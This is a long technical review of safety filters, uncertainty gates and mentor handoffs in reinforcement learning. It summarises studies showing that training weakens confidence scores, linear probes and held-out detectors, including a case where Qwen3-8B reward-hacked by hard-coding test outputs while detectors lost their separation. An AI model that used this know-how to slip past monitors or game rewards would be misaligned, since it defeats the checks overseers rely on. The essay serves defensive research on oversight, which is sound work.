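In theory, a good enough filter need not cost any performance at all. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove this for what they call a perfect filter. Let A_safe(s) be the set of actions in situation s after which some policy could still avoid failure forever. A filter φ, which turns each proposed action a into the action φ(s,a), is perfect if

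φ(s,a) is in A_safe(s), for every action a

φ(s,a) = a, for every action a in A_safe(s)

The first condition means the filter never lets a dangerous action through. The second makes it "least restrictive", meaning it never changes a safe action.

The core of the proof is short. With the filter on, the best achievable return V satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s,a)) + γE[V(s′)] }

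where s′ is the situation that follows φ(s,a). As a ranges over all actions, φ(s,a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The equation is therefore the same as

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] }

which defines the best return that any always-safe policy can achieve. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the two returns are equal. A policy that comes within ε of the best return behind the filter also comes within ε of the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays on.

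Learning algorithms that converge in ordinary environments also converge with an unchanging filter, since an environment with such a filter is still an environment. The theorem covers the end result of training but not its speed. It also doesn't cover how the policy behaves with the filter off, so the policy could depend completely on the filter.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting anything. One filter simulated whether the car could still reach a safe state after each proposed action, and the car had no accidents in five training runs on either task. A second filter used a learned estimate of safety, whose errors allowed some accidents, but fewer than occurred with two methods that had no filter. Policies trained with either filter received at least as much reward as those trained without one.

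### What errors do to the theorem

A learned uncertainty gate breaks both conditions. It flags unfamiliar but harmless actions, which can block the policy's best safe options, and it lets harmful actions through in its blind spots. The maximum in the first equation then covers the mentor's action, the safe actions that pass and the harmful actions that the gate misses. If one of those missed actions has the highest value, the best policy behind the gate takes it.

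If training uses real outcomes and the reward counts the harm, a harmful action that the gate misses scores badly, and the policy learns to avoid it. If the reward ignores the harm, or a learned model wrongly predicts a good outcome, training leads the policy toward that action.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, published in October, show how large the effect can be. In their simplest task, an object on a line must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away. The object can change its speed by at most 1 unit per second, so it needs room to brake. They trained policies behind several filters and tested each policy with its own filter:

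| Filter | Return | Safe attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −219.4 | 100% |
| Learned | −220.6 | 100% |
| Learned, weakly enforced | −208.2 | 0.01% |
| Simplified, cautious setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Simplified, permissive setting | −187.5 | 0% |

The simplified filter ignores the limit on braking. In the usual form of such a filter, the permissive setting allows a speed of up to three times the remaining distance. Half a unit from the boundary, the object could travel at 1.5 units per second, and it would need more than a full unit to stop. The policy trained behind this filter earned the highest return in the table but broke the limit every time, so a team that looked only at the return would have picked the worst filter.

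The same experiments strongly support training with a good filter. When Zhang and colleagues removed their learned filter from the policy's training, the return on the line task fell to −230.5 and the share of safe attempts to 97.5%. On a task with a simulated car, the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe attempts from 100% to 98.4%. The researchers suggest that safety fell because the policy kept proposing unsafe actions, which filled the filter's training data.

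The ablation does not include a policy that was trained without a filter and given the permissive one only at deployment. Such a policy would probably also have crossed the boundary, because the reward favors crossing it. The experiment therefore shows that training behind a bad filter offers no protection, but it does not measure how much that training added to the harm.

### Robots that play against each other

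Training with an imperfect filter can still work well. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of four-legged robots compete to reach the far end of a small field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the competing policies with that filter on, and kept it on after training.

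They compared this method, called S2C, with four others that taught safety through the training objective. They also tested those four with the same filter added only at deployment. In simulated matches where both robots had the same goal, the results were:

| Training | Win rate, no filter | Win rate, filter at deployment | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
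| Attempt ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |
| S2C, trained with the filter | – | 76.5% | – | 90.0% |

Adding the filter late made the robots safer by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to policies that kept proposing unsafe actions and so kept triggering the filter. In a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter late cut the win rate of the method that ended an attempt when a violation occurred from 68.1% to 46.0%, without making its robots safer. S2C won 77.5% of its games.

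On the drone, a penalty for breaking limits had made up for most of the mismatch. These robots had also learned to avoid violations, but that helped them much less. One likely reason is that an opponent can keep pushing a robot towards situations where the filter steps in, while a drone on a fixed path can learn to avoid them.

Wu and colleagues also tested the robots against a person, with ten trials in each role. The S2C robot scored in seven trials as the attacker and held out in seven as the defender, with three safety violations in total. The best alternative, which had no filter, scored in five and held out in six, with six violations. Ten trials per role are too few to conclude much from the difference in scores.

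Wu and colleagues prove a version of the optimality theorem for competitive games, but only for perfect filters. The S2C filter was not perfect, since one simulated game in ten still included a violation. Its errors probably did little damage, because a robot that fell over lost the game and so had nothing to gain from finding failures the filter didn't prevent.

### From filters to uncertainty gates

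In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to using an uncertainty gate. They trained a filter inside a learned model and counted it as a failure either to break a safety limit or to enter a region where the model's epistemic uncertainty was above a threshold. The policy then trained behind this filter, partly in the real task environment (itself a simulation). The new data improved the model, and the cycle began again with a filter trained from scratch.

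This approach reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with the other methods tested, both on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated two-legged walker. The cart failed at most once in each training run. The caution also reduced reward on both tasks, compared with a similar method that had no safety mechanism.

Eisele and colleagues note that the safety carries over only as far as the model has no blind spots, where it is certain but inaccurate. Collecting fresh data in every round may help, because when the policy enters a blind spot, the new data include what really happens there. A gate that designers train once and then freeze doesn't get this correction.

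*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes one cause of blind spots in such filters. The robot's model compresses its predicted observations into a short internal code, and it can give an unfamiliar scene a code similar to that of a familiar one. A detector that receives only the predicted code then reports too little uncertainty.

The case for training with the gate is therefore strong when the gate is correct, and it weakens as the gate's errors become easier to reach and more rewarding. The delivery robot earns 2 if it trained without the gate. If it trained with the gate, it earns 4, unless there is an unflagged route, like the waxed corridor, that looks better than it is. Suppose taking such a route ends in a crash worth −20. Training with the gate is then better on average only if the chance that such a route exists is below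 1 in 12. If the crash is worth −100, the chance must be below 1 in 52.

Designers can directly measure only one side of this tradeoff. They can run a plainly trained policy with the gate on, count the overrides and see how much return it loses. Training with the gate can help little if the gate fires on one decision in a thousand, but it could help a lot if the gate fires on 60% of them, as the filter did on the docking spacecraft. The chance that training with the gate would find a rewarding blind spot is much harder to estimate, because training without the gate doesn't search for one, so the resulting policy provides little evidence.

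## Can training weaken a gate that is not in the objective?

Training may make a gate less effective even if the gate's score is not part of the reward. Training changes the probabilities and internal features that many scores rely on. A penalty based on another detector can change the behaviour that the gate measures. Designers can also let the gate's results influence development through the records they use for retraining or a target for the number of handoffs.

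### Confidence before and after reinforcement learning

Many gates for language models use the policy's own confidence as the score, and ordinary training can raise that confidence even where the policy is wrong. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward based only on whether the final answer was correct. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. With that mean and variance, a gate that fires below a confidence of 0.9 can fire on at most about one answer in seven, however many answers are wrong.

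A policy can maximise the reward without putting all its probability on one correct answer, because any mixture of correct answers earns just as much. Ma and colleagues therefore overstate the reward's role when they argue that it causes this concentration by requiring it. The reward allows the concentration, but the way training reaches a high reward probably produces it.

A gate needs confidence scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, can mislead. In Ma and colleagues' mathematics tests, it fell from 0.311 to 0.248, but only because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. The gap grew where confidence exceeded accuracy.

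Two other studies measured AUROC before and after further training. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, asked Qwen3-4B whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For multiple-choice tasks, they used the probability of the chosen label instead. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, measured Qwen2.5-7B's confidence before it wrote anything and checked whether that confidence was higher on problems the model went on to solve.

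| Model and score | AUROC before | AUROC after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, token probabilities | 0.776 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 0.698 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-4B, seven tasks, self-assessment | 0.806 | 0.809 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, before answering | 0.594 | 0.320 |

(These are averages over each study's benchmarks. The table in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* gives 0.796 for the first figure, but its five results average 0.776.)

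*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues, had already reported that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. The results for ranking are more mixed. Qwen3-8B's confidence became slightly less useful in mathematics and more useful in programming. Qwen3-4B hardly changed, but it had been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so some damage may have occurred then.

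The last row is the worst. Its AUROC of 0.320 means that the model was usually more confident about the problems it would fail, so a gate would have sent the mentor mostly the wrong problems. But the same training made confidence in finished answers more useful. Taking a majority vote among only the most confident tenth of the sampled answers raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter added just 0.2 points in the original model. A gate's designers therefore can't assume that a score is still useful after training because a related one is.

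### Internal features

A gate can also read the policy's internal features, often with a linear probe. If x is the list of feature values at some layer, the probe's score is

score = w·x + b

where w and b are fixed numbers that engineers fitted earlier. If training moves x by Δ, the score moves by w·Δ, and nothing in an ordinary reward keeps that change small.

*The Probe Went Silent*, by the blogger bigsnarfdude (2026), describes a result from the *Obfuscation Atlas*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI. The AUROC of "off-domain" deception probes fell from 0.991 to 0.376 after ordinary reinforcement learning on a programming task, with no penalty from any detector. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes in small models dropped to near chance within 1,500 further training steps.

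*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result for larger models. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's worked answers. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on one test set and from −0.015 to +0.053 on another.

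The direction that separated safe from unsafe requests had nevertheless rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Rotation by an angle θ would, on its own, leave a probe with a share cos θ of the separation, which is still 82% at 35 degrees. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos couldn't test reinforcement learning, because the available models trained that way had barely changed internally.

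Whether a probe keeps working depends on the training and on the probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that storing a model's weights at lower precision left most probes intact, while fine-tuning often made them unreliable, though this varied widely between probes. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict how well a model will do on a task. One kind kept an AUROC of about 0.75 through to the final version of the model, while another kind's fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

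### Training against a different detector

Training can also change what the policy does, which can affect even a gate that shares nothing with the policy. In 2026, Aether Research tested whether training against one detector weakens others that have no part in the reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems where it earned 1 point for passing a visible test, which it could do by hard-coding the expected result instead of solving the problem. They subtracted from this reward one detector's suspicion score, between 0 and 1, times a weight, which is the same form as an uncertainty penalty.

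They used six detectors and trained against one at a time. In four of them, a weaker or a stronger language model read either the solution alone or the solution and the written reasoning. The other two were linear probes on the features of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text, so drift in the policy's own features couldn't affect the probes.

To measure what the held-out detectors lost, the researchers used d′, the separation between two groups of scores in standard deviations:

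d′ = (average score of cheating solutions − average score of honest ones) / standard deviation

If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

In one run, the researchers trained against the weaker language model with access to the reasoning. The stronger model with the same access had no part in the reward, but its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. Assuming normally distributed scores, a gate that allows false alarms on 5% of honest solutions would have caught 98% of the cheating before training and 35% afterwards. In the same run, the weaker detectors and both probes lost all ability to separate cheating from honest solutions.

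Training against the stronger language model seemed to improve the separation of most other detectors, and the policy seldom fooled that model. Training against a probe substantially reduced the separation of all four language-model detectors, perhaps more than that of the other probe, though the error ranges were wide. Even with no detector in the reward, most detectors lost a little separation, probably because the policy cheated more often as training went on.

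These results come from one model, one task and a few dozen runs, and the averages include only runs in which cheating exceeded 10% at some point. The researchers put little weight on any single number, and say they could not have predicted which way the probes and the language models would affect each other. The detectors also looked for cheating, not uncertainty. Still, a team that penalises cheating and keeps a separate uncertainty gate has a similar arrangement, and should test the gate after training instead of assuming it still works.

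### Retraining on episodes that passed

After deployment, a team may retrain the policy on the policy's own past episodes. Suppose the team keeps only the episodes in which the gate never fired, assuming they went well. Training the policy to imitate them raises the rate of missed failures from q to q/p, where p is the pass rate. Retrying until a proposal passes causes the same increase, but retraining makes it permanent.

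The increase can be far larger if the team also selects for apparent success. Suppose 2% of the delivery robot's passed trips go through the waxed corridor, where it scrapes a wall that no sensor records. Suppose these are also its fastest trips. If the team retrains the robot to imitate the fastest tenth of its passed trips, corridor trips make up 20% of the new data. Once the robot takes the corridor 20% of the time, the fastest tenth of its new passed trips all go through it. After a second round of retraining on those trips, the rare miss has become the robot's normal route, even though no reward includes an uncertainty term.

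If the team refits the uncertainty estimator on the same records, the corridor's score falls further because the corridor is now in the estimator's training data. That drop would be justified if the records included the damage, because the robot could then learn to avoid the corridor.

None of the experiments discussed here ran this loop with an uncertainty gate, but there is evidence that a modest amount of extra data can change a model's judgement in unexpected places. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but made it tend to rank chat messages the wrong way round. A record of undetected failures, unlike this added data, contains wrong labels.

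Passed episodes are also a poor basis for setting a threshold. Suppose the policy stays the same and the team resets the threshold every month so that 5% of the previous month's passed episodes would have triggered it. The gate gets stricter with each reset, and after ten months only 60% of the episodes that passed at first would still pass. The mentors' workload grows, which gives the team a reason to loosen the gate.

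### A target for handoffs

An organisation may set a target for the share of decisions that mentors handle. If a share f of the policy's proposals would do harm and the target h is smaller than f, at least f − h must get through, even with a perfect score. An imperfect score lets through more. The table assumes that 10% of proposals are harmful and that their scores lie two standard deviations above the harmless ones, with both groups normally distributed:

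| Handoff target | Harmful actions that pass, perfect score | Harmful actions that pass, d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of decisions | 0% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 6.1% |
| 2% | 8% | 8.2% |

Moving the threshold at least leaves the policy unchanged. If staff instead revise the policy until handoffs fall, they are selecting for low uncertainty scores, just like the company that ships whichever policy triggers the fewest handoffs.

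Overconfident scores can push a team towards revising the policy. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B look up documents whenever its confidence in an answer to a trivia question fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.9 increased the lookup rate only from 21.5% to 30.6%, because most confidence values were very close to 0 or 1. No threshold in that range would have met a target of 10%. Further training on correct answers, many of them the model's own, spread the values out. Thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 then gave lookup rates from 1.6% to 83.5%, and the average AUROC over seven tasks rose from 0.806 to 0.879.

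Staff can also change the handoff rate by accident if the gate relies on a language model's judgement. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal reasoner would shift its log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77, between the two. Models with only pretraining shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount, although the size depended on the wording. One sentence in the prompt can therefore have an effect similar to a large change in the threshold.

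### Shifted scores and uninformative scores

A gate that starts missing failures may have suffered either of two kinds of damage. In the first, all the scores have moved but harmful actions still score higher than harmless ones. In the second, the scores of the two groups overlap so much that no threshold can separate them. The old threshold alone can't show which has happened. In this invented example, scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the original threshold of 1.645 gives false alarms on 5% of harmless actions:

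| Scores | Average, harmless | Average, harmful | Caught with old threshold | Caught with new threshold at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 2 | 64% | 64% |
| Shifted | −1.5 | 0.5 | 13% | 64% |
| Uninformative | 0 | 0.5 | 13% | 13% |

The gate catches 13% of the harm with either damaged score. A new threshold fully repairs the shifted score, but with the nearly uninformative score, the gate would have to flag 44% of harmless actions to catch 64% of the harm.

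In the Aether experiments, held-out detectors sometimes lost the ability to tell cheating solutions from honest ones, but more often they just gave cheating solutions lower scores. A new threshold would recover much of the detection lost through lower scores. A score can also remain informative when its ranking is reversed. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC fell from 0.594 before training to 0.320 after it. Reversing the ranking would raise it to 0.680, but nobody would know to do this without labelled cases.

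When a probe's score no longer separates cases, the policy's features may still hold the information. Dingeto ran the old and new versions of each model on the same inputs and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, between their features. The map needed no labels and restored the probe's performance in all nine cases tested, while a rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar result even when a probe was part of the training objective. A frozen probe stopped flagging the unwanted behaviour while the behaviour continued, but a newly trained probe separated the cases about as well as one on the original model.

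Sometimes training removes the information a gate needs. In a separate experiment, Dingeto trained models to make their features match a reconstruction of those features, and newly trained probes also failed. A new threshold, map or probe cannot help a gate that relies on such features.

Training can also do the reverse, leaving the information intact while the model's answers no longer use it. Across the six model families in *Represented but misread*, post-training lowered the d′ of the models' answers about authorship by 0.34 on average, while probes on the text lost little. The effect varied widely, and only six of 18 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Post-training instead repaired several models' answers about whether negated statements were true. The same training can therefore affect a gate that reads features differently from one that asks the model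 a question.

### Keeping the gate independent

A separate encoder, which turns observations into features for the gate and stays fixed when the policy changes, protects the gate against drift in the policy's features. It requires extra computation at every decision, and it must represent whatever makes the policy fail, such as the coin in CoinRun. For language models, a separate judge also avoids relying on a model's assessment of its own answers, to which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces much of the overconfidence of instruction-tuned models.

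A gate that reads a frozen encoder can still weaken when the policy's behaviour changes. The probes in the Aether experiments read a frozen model, yet in one run they lost all their separation. Designers therefore need to reset the threshold after the last update, using new labelled cases from the final policy.

The number of labelled proposals they need depends on how rare harm is. If they collect n harmful proposals, set the threshold just below the lowest score among them, and conditions stay the same, the gate has a 1/(n + 1) chance of missing the next harmful proposal. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 harmful proposals, which means labelling about 1,900 proposals if 1% are harmful. If the score has become uninformative, the gate will also fire on about 95% of harmless proposals, which is a clear warning. The same sample estimates AUROC to within roughly 0.13, which is enough to distinguish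 an AUROC of 0.8 from guessing, but not an AUROC of 0.6.

Flagged proposals are hard to label because, once the mentor has taken over, nobody sees what the policy's own action would have done. Designers need a simulator or the mentor's judgement to label them. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* recommends rechecking probes by default after any change to a model's weights. It suggests first trying a repair that needs no labels, then retraining only the probes that remain unreliable.

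Designers should also limit how often the gate's results guide development. If developers keep adjusting the policy after each check, they are optimising against the detector even though it is not in the training objective. This problem is separate from the statistical one of reusing a held-out test. The Aether researchers saw detectors lose separation gradually, so a few checks during training could still reveal a decline in time to stop the run. A team can decide in advance how many checks to run and what result would stop training, and reserve one detector and its labelled cases for a single test at the end. If the policy fails that test and the team revises it, the next final test needs new cases.

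## Can uncertainty be used both in training and at deployment?

A penalty and a gate protect against different failures, so designers may want both. They can use one uncertainty estimator for both, or train with one and reserve another for the gate. They can also omit the separate gate and let the policy learn when to call the mentor.

### One estimator for both jobs

If building work closes the known route, the delivery robot trained with the penalty turns into the new corridor, where a gate using the same uncertainty estimator triggers a handover of control. The penalty kept the robot out of unfamiliar places only while it had a familiar alternative, so the gate adds protection in this case.

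The same gate does nothing about the waxed corridor, because a blind spot in a shared estimator defeats the penalty and the gate together.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used one set of scores both in training and at deployment, with good results. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. They fitted small probes to the internal features of Gemma-3-12B-IT, using labels from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two "monitoring" probes find factual claims in an answer and flag the doubtful ones. Gemma must then maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. Two "reward" probes grade the retractions and corrections, at about a ninetieth of the cost of grading with the larger model. Those grades form part of the training reward, and at deployment the same reward probes pick the best of 32 attempts.

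The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 10 from the model making fewer errors to begin with. The original model hallucinated roughly 31% less with only the monitoring probes and inserted corrections, so about half of the gain needed no training on the probes' grades.

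Two choices probably helped keep the probes reliable. During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy could change its score only by writing different text. The monitoring probes, which act as a gate, supplied no reward. Picking the best of 32 attempts applies up to 2.5 nats of further selection to a score that training has already optimised. Omitting this step made the results only slightly worse, so a cautious team could skip it.

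### A reserve estimator

Call the estimator in the penalty the training estimator, and one that designers keep for the gate the reserve estimator. Suppose a fleet of penalised robots would have 100 accidents a year without a gate. In 40 of them, something forces a robot into unfamiliar territory and the training estimator gives a high score. The other 60 happen in that estimator's blind spots, where training has driven the policy. With a perfect mentor, the gate leaves:

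| Estimators in the gate | Accidents left |
|---|---|
| Training estimator only | 60 |
| Both, and the reserve misses 10% of the blind-spot accidents | 6 |
| Both, and the reserve misses 80% of them because it uses the same features | 48 |

An ordinary test may not reveal which reserve the designers have. Suppose each estimator misses a share m of all failures, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both miss exactly the same failures. The share of the training estimator's misses that the reserve also misses is

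m + ρ(1 − m)

If m is 10%, this share is 10% when ρ is 0, 55% when ρ is 0.5 and 80% when ρ is about 0.78. All three reserves catch 90% of failures in a general test, so designers have to test the reserve on failures that the training estimator missed. If 5% of decisions fail and the training estimator misses a tenth of those failures, only one decision in 200 is such a case, and finding 30 takes about 6,000 labelled decisions.

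The result can also change with training, because a policy doesn't visit blind spots evenly. If it ends up visiting only one, the reserve catches either all of the failures there or none, and 10% is the chance that it catches none. Training can weaken the reserve even when it isn't part of the reward, as in the Aether experiments, so designers need to repeat the test on the final policy.

Two estimators are less likely to fail at the same time if they use different kinds of measurements. Another ensemble of camera-based models would probably miss the wax too. An estimator that compares wheel speed with the robot's actual movement could detect the first slip, though perhaps too late to prevent a crash.

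### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent whose caution and calls for help both come from the same set of beliefs. The agent considers many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions and gives rewards. It assigns each model a probability, or weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes more.

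To choose a policy, the agent takes the most probable models, in order, until their weights add up to more than β, a number below 1 that the designers set. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

π_β = the policy π that maximises min over ν in M_β of V_ν(π)

Here M_β is the set of models the agent kept, and V_ν(π) is the expected discounted return of policy π if model ν is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A higher β adds less probable models to the set, which makes the agent more cautious.

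Suppose the delivery robot has two models of the new corridor. Under the first, which has weight 0.9, the corridor is worth 0.7. Under the second, which has weight 0.1, the floor is slippery and the robot crashes, so the corridor is worth 0. The known route is worth 0.4 under both models. With β = 0.8, the robot keeps only the more probable model and takes the corridor. With β = 0.95, it keeps both and takes the known route.

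Pessimism alone would prevent the robot from ever finding out whether the corridor is safe, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor. At each step the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities, and compares three numbers:

- X is the value of the mentor's policy according to the models it drew.
- Y is the agent's own pessimistic value, the best worst case above.
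- Z is a positive random number, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2.

The agent hands over to the mentor if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

In the example with β = 0.95, Y is 0.4. Suppose the mentor would take the corridor if it is safe and the known route otherwise. Then X is 0.7 with probability 0.9. This value of X exceeds Y by 0.3, and Z is below 0.3 with probability 0.15, so the robot calls the mentor on 13.5% of its decisions. If the mentor drives through the corridor, as the robot would have done, and nothing goes wrong, the slippery model loses its weight, Y rises to 0.7 and the calls stop.

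Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent calls on the mentor approaches zero. The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one toy example, heads earns 1 and tails earns ½. The mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, while the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. For every such event, consider a copy of the true world in which rewards drop to zero forever once E happens. Until then the copy makes the same predictions as the truth, so no observation can count against it. If β is high enough, the copy stays in M_β, and any action that causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then does something else, or calls the mentor if every option is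 worth zero. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the true world's initial weight and c is the weight of the copy relative to it. The designers don't need to define E, or even to think of it. But β may have to be extremely high. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act for a long time at the start can raise w.

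This agent optimises directly against its own uncertainty, which is what made MOPO's penalty vulnerable. It avoids that problem as long as M_β contains the true world, which is certain whenever the true world's weight exceeds 1 − β. Because the agent takes the worst case over M_β, its pessimistic value for every policy is then at or below the policy's real value. MOPO's version of this lower bound depends on its assumption about the score.

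The theorems need assumptions of their own:

- The true world is among the agent's world-models, and the mentor's real behaviour is among its mentor-models.
- Real rewards never fall below some fixed positive number.
- For the safety theorem, the agent's models include every world within some limit on computation, and a program within a related limit can recognise E.

The first of these rules out the worst blind spots. If the robot had no slippery model, Y would be 0.7, X could not exceed 0.7, and the robot would enter the corridor without calling for help. Its caution and its calls for help would fail together, as they do when a penalty and a gate share an estimator. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by allowing a vast set of models, such as all computable ones, but this puts the calculation far beyond any real computer.

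The results also don't establish how long the agent takes to learn. In a 2020 forum post of the same title, Cohen concedes that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much more capable than a human. In a reply, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah worries that it might always defer. The theorem shows that frequent deferral must eventually end, but at a high β it could continue for longer than anyone would wait. Another commenter observes that such an agent would not take extreme action in any emergency. If only an unprecedented step could prevent a disaster, the mentor would have to take it.

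A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built a simplified version of the design with Cohen's advice. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* reports that the agent exceeded its mentor's ability, avoided unsafe outcomes with high probability and eventually stopped asking for help. This result, like the combination of caution and handoff that Ebtekar and Cohen later proposed, suggests that approximations can keep some of the design's benefits. However, a small environment contains few surprises that the agent's models could leave out.

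Plaut and colleagues leave familiarity out of the agent's objective. In their basic model, the agent never sees a reward and learns only from the mentor's answers. It acts alone when the current situation is close to relevant ones in which it has already asked the mentor, and otherwise asks. It therefore isn't rewarded for reaching situations that wrongly seem familiar, although its distance measure can still fail to detect a difference such as a newly waxed floor.

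### Learning when to defer

A policy can also learn to call the mentor as one of its actions, like the agent that Singi and colleagues compared with HULA. Such a policy can learn the mentor's weaknesses. Suppose the policy has a 70% chance of being right about some kind of case and the mentor only 60%. A gate that hands over control whenever confidence is below 80% makes an error more likely here, while a policy trained with this mentor can learn to handle the case itself.

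The drawback is that the policy learns to call only where calling seems worthwhile. In the waxed corridor, the learned model predicts a high return, so a call looks like a waste of time and the policy learns not to make it.

Researchers have compared learned rejection with an ordinary threshold in *selective classification*, where a classifier may decline to label difficult cases. The aim is to make as few errors as possible at a given coverage, which is the share of cases the classifier labels. Designers apply the simplest rule, softmax response, after training. It rejects a case if the highest probability the classifier gives to any class is below a threshold. Designers choose the threshold on separate data to get the desired coverage.

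In *SelectiveNet* (2019), Geifman and El-Yaniv instead trained the rejection rule together with the classifier. The network has an extra output, gᵢ, between 0 and 1, for how fully it accepts case i. If ℓᵢ is the classifier's loss on that case, training minimises

Σ ℓᵢgᵢ / Σ gᵢ + k × max(0, c − average of gᵢ)²

The first term is the average loss on accepted cases. The second, weighted by k, penalises the network for accepting less than the target share c. Suppose that eight of ten images have a loss of 0.1 and the other two have a loss of 2. The average loss is 0.48 if the network accepts all ten and 0.1 if it rejects the two hard ones, so at a target coverage of 80%, rejecting them lowers the loss without incurring the penalty. Another output has to label every image during training so that the network keeps learning from the hard ones. Designers discard this output after training.

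*SelectiveNet* made fewer errors than softmax response on an ordinary classifier at coverages between 70% and 95%, but the comparison changed both the classifier and the rejection rule. Feng and colleagues later tested the rejection rule separately by keeping the jointly trained network, ignoring its rejection output and applying softmax response to its class probabilities. This did better than using the rejection output on every dataset and at every coverage they tested. They concluded that joint training had helped by producing a better classifier, not a better rejection rule. One likely reason is that a large network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, so the rejection output has few errors to learn from.

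This supports choosing the rejection rule after training, but not ignoring rejection during training, because Feng and colleagues' recommended recipe also adds a term to the training loss that rewards confident predictions. This term resembles the confidence rewards that led language models to collapse, except that the classifier also trains on correct labels. Their result is also not conclusive, since *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compared 18 methods, including theirs, on 44 datasets and found that none was clearly best.

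Rules applied after training have faults of their own. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* shows that softmax response, the probability given to the top class, depends on the scale of the network's raw class scores. Suppose one class is 1 point behind the top class for image A, while four classes are 2 points behind for image B. The top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.65, so the gate ranks A as more reliable. If the network doubled all its raw scores, every label would stay the same, but the probabilities would become 0.88 and 0.93, and the gate would rank B as more reliable. The paper proposes confidence scores that use the raw scores instead, inspired by the gap between the top class and the others. Designers can make this change without retraining the network. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes another option, taking the confidence from an earlier snapshot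 of the same network.

These comparisons also involve an easier problem than the one a robot faces. Training can make a classifier confidently wrong, but it can't lead the classifier to inputs where the rejection rule fails, because the classifier doesn't control which images it receives. A robot's policy affects which situations it encounters, so training can lead it to ones where a learned rule fails.

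### Should designers train on a detector at all?

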